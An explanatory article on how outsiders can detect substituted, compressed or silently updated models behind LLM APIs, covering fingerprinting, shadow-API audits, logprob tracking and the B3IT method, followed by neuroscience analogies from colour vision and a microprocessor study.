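A two-sample test can show that an endpoint isn't serving the expected model without identifying the substitute. To identify it, a user can compare its fingerprint, or characteristic pattern of answers, with those of many candidates. LLMmap, developed by Pasquini and colleagues, is the best-known tool for this. It sends a small set of prompts designed to get different answers from different models, converts the answers into a list of numbers, and finds the nearest entry in a database of known models.

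Other researchers train a classifier on ordinary answers. Sun and colleagues (2025) reported that this distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models from the same series with about 80%. Cai and colleagues then tried the same approach to distinguish four models from their compressed copies. They trained the classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version, but accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

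Compression may still be detectable from text, because the classifiers judged one answer at a time, while a two-sample test can combine small differences across hundreds of answers. The evidence that this works for compressed models is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing was effective at detecting 8-bit copies. Cai and colleagues found that its detection rate stayed below 20% for smaller 8-bit models and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would wrongly flag an endpoint serving the advertised model.

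Both teams used 25 Wikipedia prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. Cai's team estimated significance by shuffling the answers, which can weaken the test, but Gao's team checked that procedure and found the same trends. The disagreement remains unexplained, so passing the test is only weak evidence that a small model is running at full precision.

### When a provider mixes models

A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If that model handles a share $q$ of requests, the average features of the answers move a fraction $q$ of the way towards the cheaper model's. MMD is a squared distance, so it falls to $q^2$ of its value under full substitution, or 4% when the share is 20%. Cai and colleagues tested this with large Llama models and their 8-bit copies, and at 20% the test rejected the mixture no more often than it would reject the real model.

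They conclude that mixing defeats the test, but a larger sample could restore much of its power. Random variation in the estimated MMD shrinks in proportion to the number of answers, so about 25 times as many answers should compensate for a discrepancy 25 times smaller. An audit that cost 93 cents would cost about $23. In simulations, Miao and colleagues could estimate the substitute's share, though they assumed it was the same for every prompt.

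A provider that recognises audits is harder to catch, because it could send suspicious requests to the real model and all others to the cheap one. Both two-sample tests repeat the same prompts many times, which makes them easy to recognise. More varied prompts would be less conspicuous, but each would yield fewer answers to compare.

Cai and colleagues therefore suggest trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can certify which software and weights they are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using one reduced the number of tokens generated per second by less than 3%. But providers have to install the system and offer the certificates, and a dishonest provider has little reason to do so.

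### The audit of shadow APIs

The largest of these audits of closed models covers shadow APIs, services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they send requests. Many customers use them because the official APIs are expensive or unavailable in their country. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services and found their addresses in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three popular services, which they called A, E and H. Each offered the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, making 24 endpoints in all.

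LLMmap matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%) to a model other than the advertised one. Another three matched the advertised model but were much further from its reference fingerprint than the official API was. The team also ran Model Equality Testing on two to four sets of questions per endpoint. Their summary table appears to count an endpoint as failing if the test rejected it on at least two sets.

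| | Failed Model Equality Testing | Passed Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or far from the reference in LLMmap | 13 | 1 |
| Passed LLMmap | 2 | 8 |

The tests agree on 21 endpoints. If a single rejection counted as a failure, they would agree on 20, so the result doesn't depend much on that rule.

To estimate the error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three with known substitutes. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. The figures for Model Equality Testing were 4.7% and 18.7%. At these rates, chance can't explain 11 mismatches. But LLMmap's database already included every substitute in this trial, and it may not include the models behind a real service.

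LLMmap reports the nearest entry in its database, even if nothing there is close. It matched the GPT-5 endpoints of services A and E to GLM-4-9B, a small open model, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5. The distance between the official GPT-5 endpoint and its own reference was 13.1. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API. A model with 9 billion parameters is unlikely to come that close to GPT-5. The two endpoints differed from the official one in some way, but the match to GLM-4-9B is doubtful.

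Seven of the 11 mismatches involved another model from the same developer, and two of those are hard to explain as fraud. LLMmap matched one endpoint offered as GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o, and one offered as GPT-5 mini to GPT-5. A reseller has no financial reason to provide a larger, more expensive model than the customer ordered.

The evidence against service H's version of GPT-4o mini is stronger. LLMmap matched it to Qwen2.5-7B, Model Equality Testing rejected it on both sets of questions, and its mathematics score fell sharply. The real Qwen2.5-7B nearly equals GPT-4o mini on GPQA but scores only 3.3% on AIME, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o mini. Service H charged 9% more than OpenAI for this endpoint.

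An endpoint that serves the right model can still give very different answers. LLMmap matched Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly on all three services, though one match was unusually distant. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official API scored 83.8%, while the three services scored about 37%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. This could also have happened by accident. A relay program that failed to pass on the reasoning setting would have the same effect, and 11 of the 17 services run on similar open-source software.

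This is why a failed test shows a difference but not its cause, which could be a substitute model, a hidden instruction, a different temperature or a limit on reasoning. A passed test shows only that the auditor found no difference with those prompts on that day. The service could switch models the next day or already be using another model for other requests. The 46% applies only to the three services tested, and the team doesn't extend it to the other 14.

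### Tracing one model to another

A related question is whether a developer built one model from another, for example by fine-tuning an open model in breach of its licence, or by training a new model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. An ordinary two-sample test can't determine this, because a descendant's answers differ from its parent's. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, and after 42 training steps their test detected the change more than half the time, even when they trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia passages.

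A provenance test therefore has to check whether two models are more alike than unrelated models would be. MMD is a starting point because it measures distance. Among 13 models, Gao and colleagues found that those from the same family were usually closer than those of similar size. Llama 3 and 3.1 were close together, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and a preview version of GPT-4 were not. A small distance alone can't show that one model was derived from another, because similar training data can also make models alike.

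Full logprobs can give much stronger evidence of fine-tuning. If the developer left the output matrix unchanged, the fine-tuned model has exactly the same image as the original. Finlayson and colleagues suggest using this to catch companies that sell open models whose licences forbid commercial use.

Fine-tuning that changes the output matrix $W$ can still leave traces of the parent model. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, adds a matrix of low rank $r$ to the original weights. If LoRA is applied to $W$ in a model of width $d$, the parent's and descendant's outputs together span at most $d + r$ dimensions. With a width of 4,096 and an $r$ of 16, that is 4,112 dimensions, whereas two unrelated models of that width would normally span 8,192. Ordinary fine-tuning can change $W$ in every direction, so it may leave no such overlap.

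A distilled model learns its own output matrix, so its image doesn't reveal which model it was distilled from, and the only evidence left is similarity in the text. Zhang and colleagues warn that black-box tests can't determine whether a substitute is a distilled, fine-tuned or compressed version of another model. A sufficiently faithful copy could pass both of their tests.

Developers can make a model's descendants easier to identify by planting a mark before release, for example by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. If a suspected descendant gives the same answer, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the mark has to survive any later training, and developers can't add it to copies that others have already downloaded.

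## Detecting unannounced changes to a model

A customer without a trusted copy of a model can still compare an endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of this kind. It tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same eight sets of questions and found large changes in some of the scores.

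| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites (accuracy) | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (accuracy) | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Writing code that passes its tests as returned | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Answering opinion surveys (response rate) | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| US medical exam (accuracy) | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |

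Several of the drops in GPT-4's scores are weak evidence of a decline in its ability, though many readers took the results as proof that it was getting worse. In June, GPT-4 had begun wrapping its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's pass rate was 70%, up from 52% for the earlier version.

The prime-number result has a similar problem. The first version of the paper tested only primes, and Gizmodo reported that GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from nearly 100% to 2.4%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology), Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always "composite", so the model had mainly changed its default guess.

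Chen and colleagues later added their own composite numbers, which gave the figures in the table. They drew these from the whole range between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the last digit ruled it out would have scored about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, which probably explains why they saw no sign of an ability to tell primes from composites.

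The clearest evidence comes from counting happy numbers, which are numbers that lead to 1 when repeatedly replaced with the sum of their squared digits (13 gives 10, then 1). When the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 27% in March and 32% in June. When the prompt did ask for it, the March version wrote about 2,160 characters and scored 83.6%, while the June version wrote about 10 characters and scored 35.2%. The June version had stopped following the instruction. It may still have been able to count happy numbers, but a product built on the old prompt would have broken anyway.

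Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers vary when the model has not changed, a baseline that every method of detecting changes needs. GPT-3.5 gave a different opinion on 27% of survey questions in June than in March, whereas two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% and two runs of the June version on 7.0%.

### Names that stay the same

OpenAI had given the March and June versions separate names, so customers could tell them apart. Detection matters more when a model changes but its name doesn't. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently points to. The name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive DeepSeek releases over 19 months. DeepSeek recorded them in its release notes,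 but a program that used the name would have switched models without any change to its code.

A provider can also change how a model behaves without changing its weights. Abraham and Bucknall list changes to system prompts (the provider's standing instructions to the model), safety filters, search tools, the routing of requests between models, and the amount of computation per answer. None of the nine companies lets outsiders verify that the system they are using is the one described in the company's published safety tests, so outsiders must look for changes in the outputs.

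### What geometry could reveal about a change

Full outputs could show what kind of change a provider had made. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues proposed comparing the logits and the model image before and after the change. The table gives their interpretations and the evidence for each.

| What changes | Interpretation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the logits nor the image | No update | Proposed, without a test |
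| The logits only | New hidden prompt, or fine-tuning of only part of the model | Follows from the mathematics, without a test |
| The image, by a low-rank amount | LoRA update | Proposed, with the search for an efficient algorithm left to future work |
| The image | Full fine-tuning | Shown on saved checkpoints of Pythia-70m |

For example, the logits of the four-token model from the earlier sections always satisfy $z_3 = z_1 + z_2$ and $z_4 = z_1 - z_2$. If the provider adds a hidden instruction, the same prompt produces a new hidden state and new logits, but the new logits still satisfy both equations because $W$ hasn't changed.

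Suppose the provider changes the last row of $W$ from (1, −1) to (2, −1). This change has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA update. The first equation still holds, while the second becomes $z_4 = 2z_1 - z_2$. The old and new outputs together span three dimensions. If the provider had retrained every row, the outputs would normally span all four.

The interpretations are less certain than they look in the table. LoRA changes the image only if the developer applies it to the output matrix. Many developers apply it only to the attention layers, and that would look the same as a new hidden prompt. A different GPU can also alter the logits slightly, so "neither changes" will rarely be literally true.

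The Pythia test compared known checkpoints of an open model, and nobody has published a diagnosis of a commercial update using this method. Since the API restrictions of 2024, outsiders have mostly had to use methods that detect a change without classifying it.

### Tracking a few logprobs

Chauvin and colleagues showed in 2025 that very little output is enough for this. Their method, logprob tracking, sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the logprobs that come with it, usually 20. It repeats this many times and compares each token's average logprob in two periods. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the averages for token $i$ before and after, and $n$ tokens appear in the replies, the test statistic is

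$$S = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|.$$

Suppose an API returns two logprobs per reply, and the user sends the ferry prompt three times in each period.

| Period | "noon" | Average | "six" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −0.40, −0.41, −0.42 | −0.41 | −1.38, −1.40, −1.42 | −1.40 |
| After | −0.44, −0.45, −0.46 | −0.45 | −1.30, −1.32, −1.34 | −1.32 |

The averages differ by 0.04 and 0.08, so $S$ is 0.06. To test whether chance could explain this, the user divides the six replies into two groups of three in every possible way and recalculates $S$ each time. There are 20 divisions, counting each twice because either group can come first. Only the original division and the same division with its groups swapped give a value as high as 0.06, so the probability of getting such a value by chance is 2 in 20, or 0.1. This is the lowest probability possible with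 three replies per period. With ten per period, there are 184,756 divisions and the lowest possible probability is about 0.00001.

If one reply listed "dawn" instead of "six", the method would give "six" the lowest logprob in that reply, because a token missing from the list can't be more likely than any token on it.

### Why identical requests get different logprobs

The user can't just check whether the logprobs are equal, because they differ even when the model hasn't changed. This is partly because computers round each sum, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a computer that kept three significant digits would get 100 if it started with 100 and added 0.4 twice, since it would round 100.4 down to 100 each time. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 101.

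Serving software processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it does the calculations. A customer's logprobs therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs.

These fluctuations have stable averages, as seen in the logprobs that GPT-4.1 returned for "x" over two weeks in August 2025. If single logprobs typically differ from their average by 0.05, averages of ten independent replies differ from it by only about 0.016. Averaging reduces random variation but does not remove lasting shifts, including those caused by new hardware.

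### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of a model. They applied it to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 copies. Some copies were trained for another 1 to 512 steps, using either ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA. Others had random noise added to their weights, or had 0.1% to 100% of their weights removed. The team mixed the test prompts with other requests to reproduce the fluctuations of a busy server.

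Each method's score was its AUC, the chance that its statistic is higher when comparing the original model with an altered copy than when comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. One rival method compared scores on 100 algebra questions from the MMLU exam. The other was Model Equality Testing, the two-sample test from the previous section.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Tokens per test | Cost per year |
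|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 48 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | About 220,000 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | About 49,000 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the exam overlap, so logprob tracking's main advantage over the exam is its lower price. The yearly costs are for one sample per hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A test uses ten samples from each of the two periods, so it requires 20 hours of data. The low score for Model Equality Testing is consistent with its earlier success, because many of the changes in TinyChange are much smaller than replacing or compressing a model.

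Logprob tracking detected the removal of just a thousandth of a model's weights with an AUC of 0.9. The exam reached that AUC only when about a sixteenth of the weights were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were.

Chauvin and colleagues say that their method detects a single step of fine-tuning. This is true of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning was hard to detect with every method. In the smallest Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move them as far.

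### Four months of monitoring

The low price let the team monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. In the table, an endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year, or two for six months each.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 14 |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 18 |
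| Azure | 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 36 |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 0.8 | 71 |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 42.8 | 0.86 | 189 |

No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the team asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 affected both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model, so there were probably about 35 separate events.

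Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, which only partly explains the difference. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 per endpoint per year, while the other providers had 34 in 31.5, or 1.08 per endpoint per year.

The true number of changes could be much higher, because the team set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and counted a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An $S$ of 1 means the typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. Many of the subtle changes that the method detected in the laboratory would fall below this threshold. An update that a provider phased in over several weeks would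 too, since each day's replies would differ little from the previous day's.

### Detection from text alone

Logprob tracking can't be used on an API that hides logprobs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed B3IT, which needs only the first token of each answer. It relies on prompts called border inputs, for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

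Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a user would need tens of thousands of replies to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its probability rises to 99.995%, and a few replies are enough. With only two tokens, the strength of the signal in each reply, according to their theory, is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = p(1-p)\,\frac{\delta^2}{T^2},$$

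where $p$ is the probability of the leading token, $\delta$ is how far the update moves the gap between the logits, and $T$ is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, $p(1-p)$ stays at 0.25 and the signal grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. If one token is clearly ahead, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $1/T^2$ grows, and the signal disappears.

Exact ties should almost never occur, but models store logits with limited precision, and the logits fluctuate between requests. The output can therefore alternate between two nearly tied tokens even at temperature 0. These fluctuations complicate logprob tracking, but they help reveal border inputs.

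To find border inputs, the team sent each of a set of short prompts three times and kept those that got more than one answer. They chose five and recorded 50 answers to each as a reference. A later check takes three new answers per prompt. If a prompt's reference answers are evenly split between two tokens, its three new answers will all match by chance a quarter of the time. If all five prompts are split this way, the chance of this happening for every prompt is about 1 in 1,000.

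On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, adapted to a temperature of 0, reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67. Logprob tracking was slightly more accurate than B3IT.

The team then found border inputs on 78% of the 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints it tested. The method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. GPT-6 Astra would pose a similar problem, since users can't turn off its reasoning or adjust its temperature.

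In a separate trial, B3IT checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One matches a change listed in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, which has about twice as many parameters. This match confirms that the method can detect a real substitution, although the provider had disclosed this one.

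### Changes that outsiders noticed first

Customers sometimes notice a problem before the company explains it. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool, to three changes. One of them, made on 4 March, lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long delays made the interface appear frozen. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users had reported problems for six weeks. Their symptoms varied widely because each change affected different users at different times.

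These users had no statistical test, and monitoring the API wouldn't have helped them, because Anthropic had changed the software around the model while the weights and the API stayed the same.

An earlier case did involve systematic measurement but is less convincing. In January 2026, qwesr123's *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking* pointed to an independent tracker that showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over a month on a set of programming tasks. A member of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a fault had entered the software on 26 January and the team had removed it on 28 January. A two-day fault can't account for much of a month-long decline. A co-author of the related SWE-bench test also replied that the tracker seemed to run only 50 tasks, once a day. If the model solves about half of them, chance alone moves each day's score by around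 7 percentage points.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. A problem that affects only some requests is harder to find by averaging. If the bugs had shifted the logprobs by 2 in 16% of replies, the averages would have moved by only 0.32, well below the threshold of the four-month study.

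### What an alarm leaves open

A new GPU, a new system prompt and new weights can all change the logprobs for "x", and you can't tell the cause from the size of the shift. Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's account of an update to its serving software in August 2025 that reduced the quality of some Claude Opus 4.1 answers for 56.5 hours. The company hadn't released new weights, but an outsider who measured the drop could easily have concluded that Anthropic had replaced the model with a cheaper one.

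The pattern of a change sometimes suggests its cause. On one endpoint in the four-month study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens. If an open model changes on only one of five hosts, the cause is probably local to that host.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that the cause of a change matters less than it seems, because any lasting change to the outputs can affect a product or an experiment and providers should disclose it. This is reasonable for a customer who wants stability, but a regulator needs to know the cause more, since new weights may call for new safety tests and a new GPU probably doesn't.

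A provider can also change its service without triggering an alarm. It could shorten its answers without affecting the first token, recognise the letter "x" and return stored logprobs, or change how it handles only certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic's apps sent prompts that its safety filters had flagged for Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that sends only harmless prompts would never reach the second model or detect a change to the filters.

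Providers could remove some of this guesswork by identifying exactly what they serve. Abraham and Bucknall point to Replicate, a hosting company that labels each version of a model with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new code. They say this lets an evaluator verify later that the version is identical. But the customer never sees the files and has to trust the host to run the version the code identifies.

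## What neuroscience shows about inferring mechanism from behaviour

Like API users, scientists who study the eye and the brain have long tried to infer how a system works inside from what it does. They worked out the number of colour receptor types in the eye more than a century before anyone measured the receptors directly. But when researchers applied the standard methods of neuroscience to an old computer chip whose design engineers already knew, the methods didn't lead them to that design, even though they could record everything inside the chip.

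### Three numbers for any colour

In his 1801 lecture *On the theory of light and colours*, the physician Thomas Young argued that a point on the retina could hardly contain a separate kind of particle for every possible colour. He concluded that the number of kinds had to be limited, "for instance" to three, which he took to respond to red, yellow and blue. He argued from plausibility and used no measurements.

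The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On the Theory of Compound Colours* (1860), supplied the measurements. His two main observers were himself and his wife. As Wandell, Goossens and Brainard (2024), in *Deriving the cone fundamentals*, explain, they adjusted the intensities of three spectral lights until the mixture matched daylight. From many such matches, Maxwell calculated how much of three fixed lights, the primaries, would match any single wavelength. (For some wavelengths, the observer has to add one of the primaries to the other side of the match.)

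Hermann von Helmholtz and David Brewster both rejected the idea that three was enough, though Helmholtz later changed his mind. Maxwell found that two matching lights could stop matching when he placed a coloured filter between them and the eye. Physically identical lights would have kept matching, so this contradicted Brewster's view that colour was a physical property of light and that lights that looked the same were the same.

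The lights match because the eye reduces each of them to three numbers. In daylight, people see with three types of cone, the receptor cells most sensitive to long, middle and short wavelengths (L, M and S). A cone's response depends on how many photons it absorbs, whatever their wavelength. If $e$ lists a light's energy at 81 wavelengths, from 380 to 780 nanometres (nm) in steps of 5, and $K$ is a matrix with the three cones' sensitivities as its columns, then the cones' responses are

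$$r = K^\top e.$$

Two lights with the same $r$ give the brain the same input, so they look the same in the same surroundings, even though the brain processes $r$ in complicated ways.

In a language model the order is reversed, and the narrow linear step, multiplication by the output matrix $W$, comes after the complicated layers. In both systems, an outsider can count the dimensions of the linear step without understanding the rest.

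The count doesn't show where the step is in the visual system, or whether each dimension corresponds to a separate cell type. Ewald Hering, for example, proposed that colour vision uses opposing signals, such as red against green. Wandell and colleagues point out that Maxwell's results would have been just as useful for colour photography if the cones themselves had worked that way. The count also depends on the conditions. Rods, a fourth type of receptor, work in dim light, so experimenters use bright lights to keep them from affecting the matches.

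### The matrix that matching leaves unknown

Matching experiments leave the same kind of ambiguity about the cones as logits do about $W$. For example, an eye might have only two receptor types, P and Q, in a world with three wavelengths.

| Receptor | Short | Middle | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 2 |

One unit of short-wavelength light plus one unit of long-wavelength light gives a response of 3 in both receptors. One unit of middle-wavelength light gives the same responses, so the two lights match. They would also match for a second eye with sensitivities of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), because both lights give a response of 1 in each of its receptors.

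Any other two lights that match for one eye also match for the other. P is twice the second eye's first receptor plus its second, and Q is the first plus twice the second, so lights that produce the same responses in one eye's receptors also do so in the other's. Sensitivities can't be negative, which rules out some alternatives but neither of these eyes.

In a real matching experiment, the researcher obtains three colour-matching functions, which give the amount of each primary needed to match each wavelength. As the columns of a matrix $C$, they satisfy

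$$C = KA,$$

where $A$ is an unknown invertible $3 \times 3$ matrix. This has the same form as the matrix $WG$ that Carlini and colleagues recovered from logits.

$C$ may not be the answer. The second eye's sensitivities are the first eye's colour-matching functions, with short- and long-wavelength light as primaries. According to *Cone Photoreceptor Sensitivities and Unique Hue Chromatic Responses* (Pridmore, 2013), direct measurements showed that the cones' sensitivities peak at yellowish, greenish and bluish hues, although researchers had expected them to be the red, green and blue matching functions.

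The eye leaves far fewer unknowns than a large language model, because $A$ has nine entries and $G$ has millions. Stockman and Sharpe (2000), in *The spectral sensitivities of the middle- and long-wavelength-sensitive cones*, reduce the nine unknowns to five by treating the S cones as insensitive to the red primary and ignoring the overall scale of each cone's sensitivity.

### Observers with a missing receptor

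Suppose someone has receptor P but not Q, and so can match any wavelength with any other by adjusting the intensity. One unit of short-wavelength light matches two thirds of a unit of middle or two units of long, so P's sensitivities to short, middle and long wavelengths must be in the ratio 2:3:1. This resolves the ambiguity about P, provided that P is the same in this person as in everyone else.

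Some colour-blind people come close to this. Protanopes lack working L cones, deuteranopes lack M cones and tritanopes lack S cones. Arthur König realised that if their remaining cones were normal, the colours they confused could reveal the sensitivities of normal cones. That assumption became known as the loss hypothesis, and for a long time nobody could check it in individual observers.

Stockman and Sharpe used genetics to choose nine protanopes and 20 deuteranopes whose genes produced normal pigments. Earlier studies had used people of unknown genotype, some of whom may have had hybrid genes and abnormal pigments.

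Each man viewed a reference light of 560 nm that alternated with a test light 25 times a second, and adjusted the test light's intensity until the flicker disappeared or was as faint as possible. A violet background kept the rods and S cones from contributing, so only one cone type was active. If the test light had to be twice as intense at one wavelength as at another to cancel the flicker, the cone was half as sensitive to the first. The men repeated the adjustment 10 to 30 times at each of up to 31 wavelengths.

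Stockman and Sharpe then looked for the combination of colour-matching functions that best fitted each cone's measured sensitivity. After they allowed for differences in the pigments of the lens and retina, the typical errors were about 4% to 10%. They used the flicker data mainly to choose the matrix and took the curves from the matching data, which are more precise.

Measurements in people with normal vision provide some support for the loss hypothesis. Stockman, MacLeod and Johnson (1993), in *Spectral sensitivities of the human cones*, temporarily suppressed one cone type by abruptly changing the colour of the background. The sensitivities they measured, mostly in such people, agreed well with those of the colour-blind men.

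In 2024, Wandell and colleagues showed that the colour-blind observers' matches are enough without any data from normal observers. A protanope has M and S cones and a tritanope has L and M cones, so the M cone is the only type they share. Each person's two matching functions span a plane in the space of wavelengths, and the two planes meet along a line. The M cone's sensitivity must lie on that line:

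$$m = C_p x_p = C_t x_t.$$

Here $C_p$ and $C_t$ contain the protanope's and tritanope's matching functions, and the equation determines the unknown pairs of numbers $x_p$ and $x_t$ up to an overall scale. The other two pairs of observers give the L and S cones in the same way. Estimates from measurements made in the 1930s and 1950s were within about 25% of the modern standard over most of the spectrum. The old data had flaws, including a deuteranope curve that Wandell and colleagues considered wrong and replaced.

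To do what these observers do, an API user would need a copy of the model that lacked one entry of the hidden state but was otherwise unchanged, and only someone with the weights could make it. Fine-tuned versions that keep the original output matrix don't help, because their outputs span the same subspace.

### Checking the answer inside the eye

Researchers have since measured cones and their pigments directly. Stockman and Sharpe compared their results with 1983 measurements by Dartnall, Bowmaker and Mollon, who passed a narrow beam of light through single cones from seven people. *Spectral sensitivity of cones of the monkey Macaca fascicularis* (1987) describes electrical recordings from 41 macaque cones. *Absorption spectra of human cone pigments* (1992) reports measurements of pigments produced by cultured cells into which human pigment genes had been inserted. The table gives the wavelength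 of peak sensitivity in nanometres.

| Method | S | M | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred from behaviour | 420.7 | 530.3 | 558.9 |
| Light through single human cones | 419.0 | 530.8 | 558.4 |
| Recordings from macaque cones | 430 | 531 | 561 |
| Pigments from human genes | 426 | 530 | 552 and 557 (two variants) |

The behavioural estimates are within 2 nm of the peaks that Dartnall and colleagues measured. The macaque recordings also predicted human colour matches well.

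The light-beam measurements are too noisy away from the peaks to test the rest of the curves. Electrical recordings from human cones agree well with the inferred curves at short wavelengths, but some fall off more slowly at long ones. Stockman and Sharpe suggest that this is because the light in the recordings crossed the cone from the side, whereas light normally travels along it. The International Commission on Illumination later adopted Stockman and Sharpe's estimates as a standard (Stockman and Rider, 2023, *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities*).

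### A chip whose design was known

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, which engineers fully understand.

Another team had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting simulation let Jonas and Kording read the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. They simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they treated the start-up of each game as a behaviour.

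They hoped to find the explanation of the chip that an electrical engineering student learns. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and passes numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders built from logic gates, which are made of transistors.

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | There is physically only one type |
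| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | They perform general functions, such as addition |
| Compare each transistor's activity with pixel brightness | A few transistors strongly tuned to brightness | The five examples shown aren't directly related to it |
| Correlate the activity of transistors | Very weak links between pairs, but coordinated activity across 64 transistors | The interactions are simple |
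| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
| Predict one region's activity from another's past (Granger causality) | Some correct links, but none from the accumulator to the registers in *Pitfall* | The accumulator, which holds results, does affect the registers |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little of the computation |

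The disabling experiment is the easiest to misread. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. By their count, 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped one. (These add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) A careless researcher could conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*.

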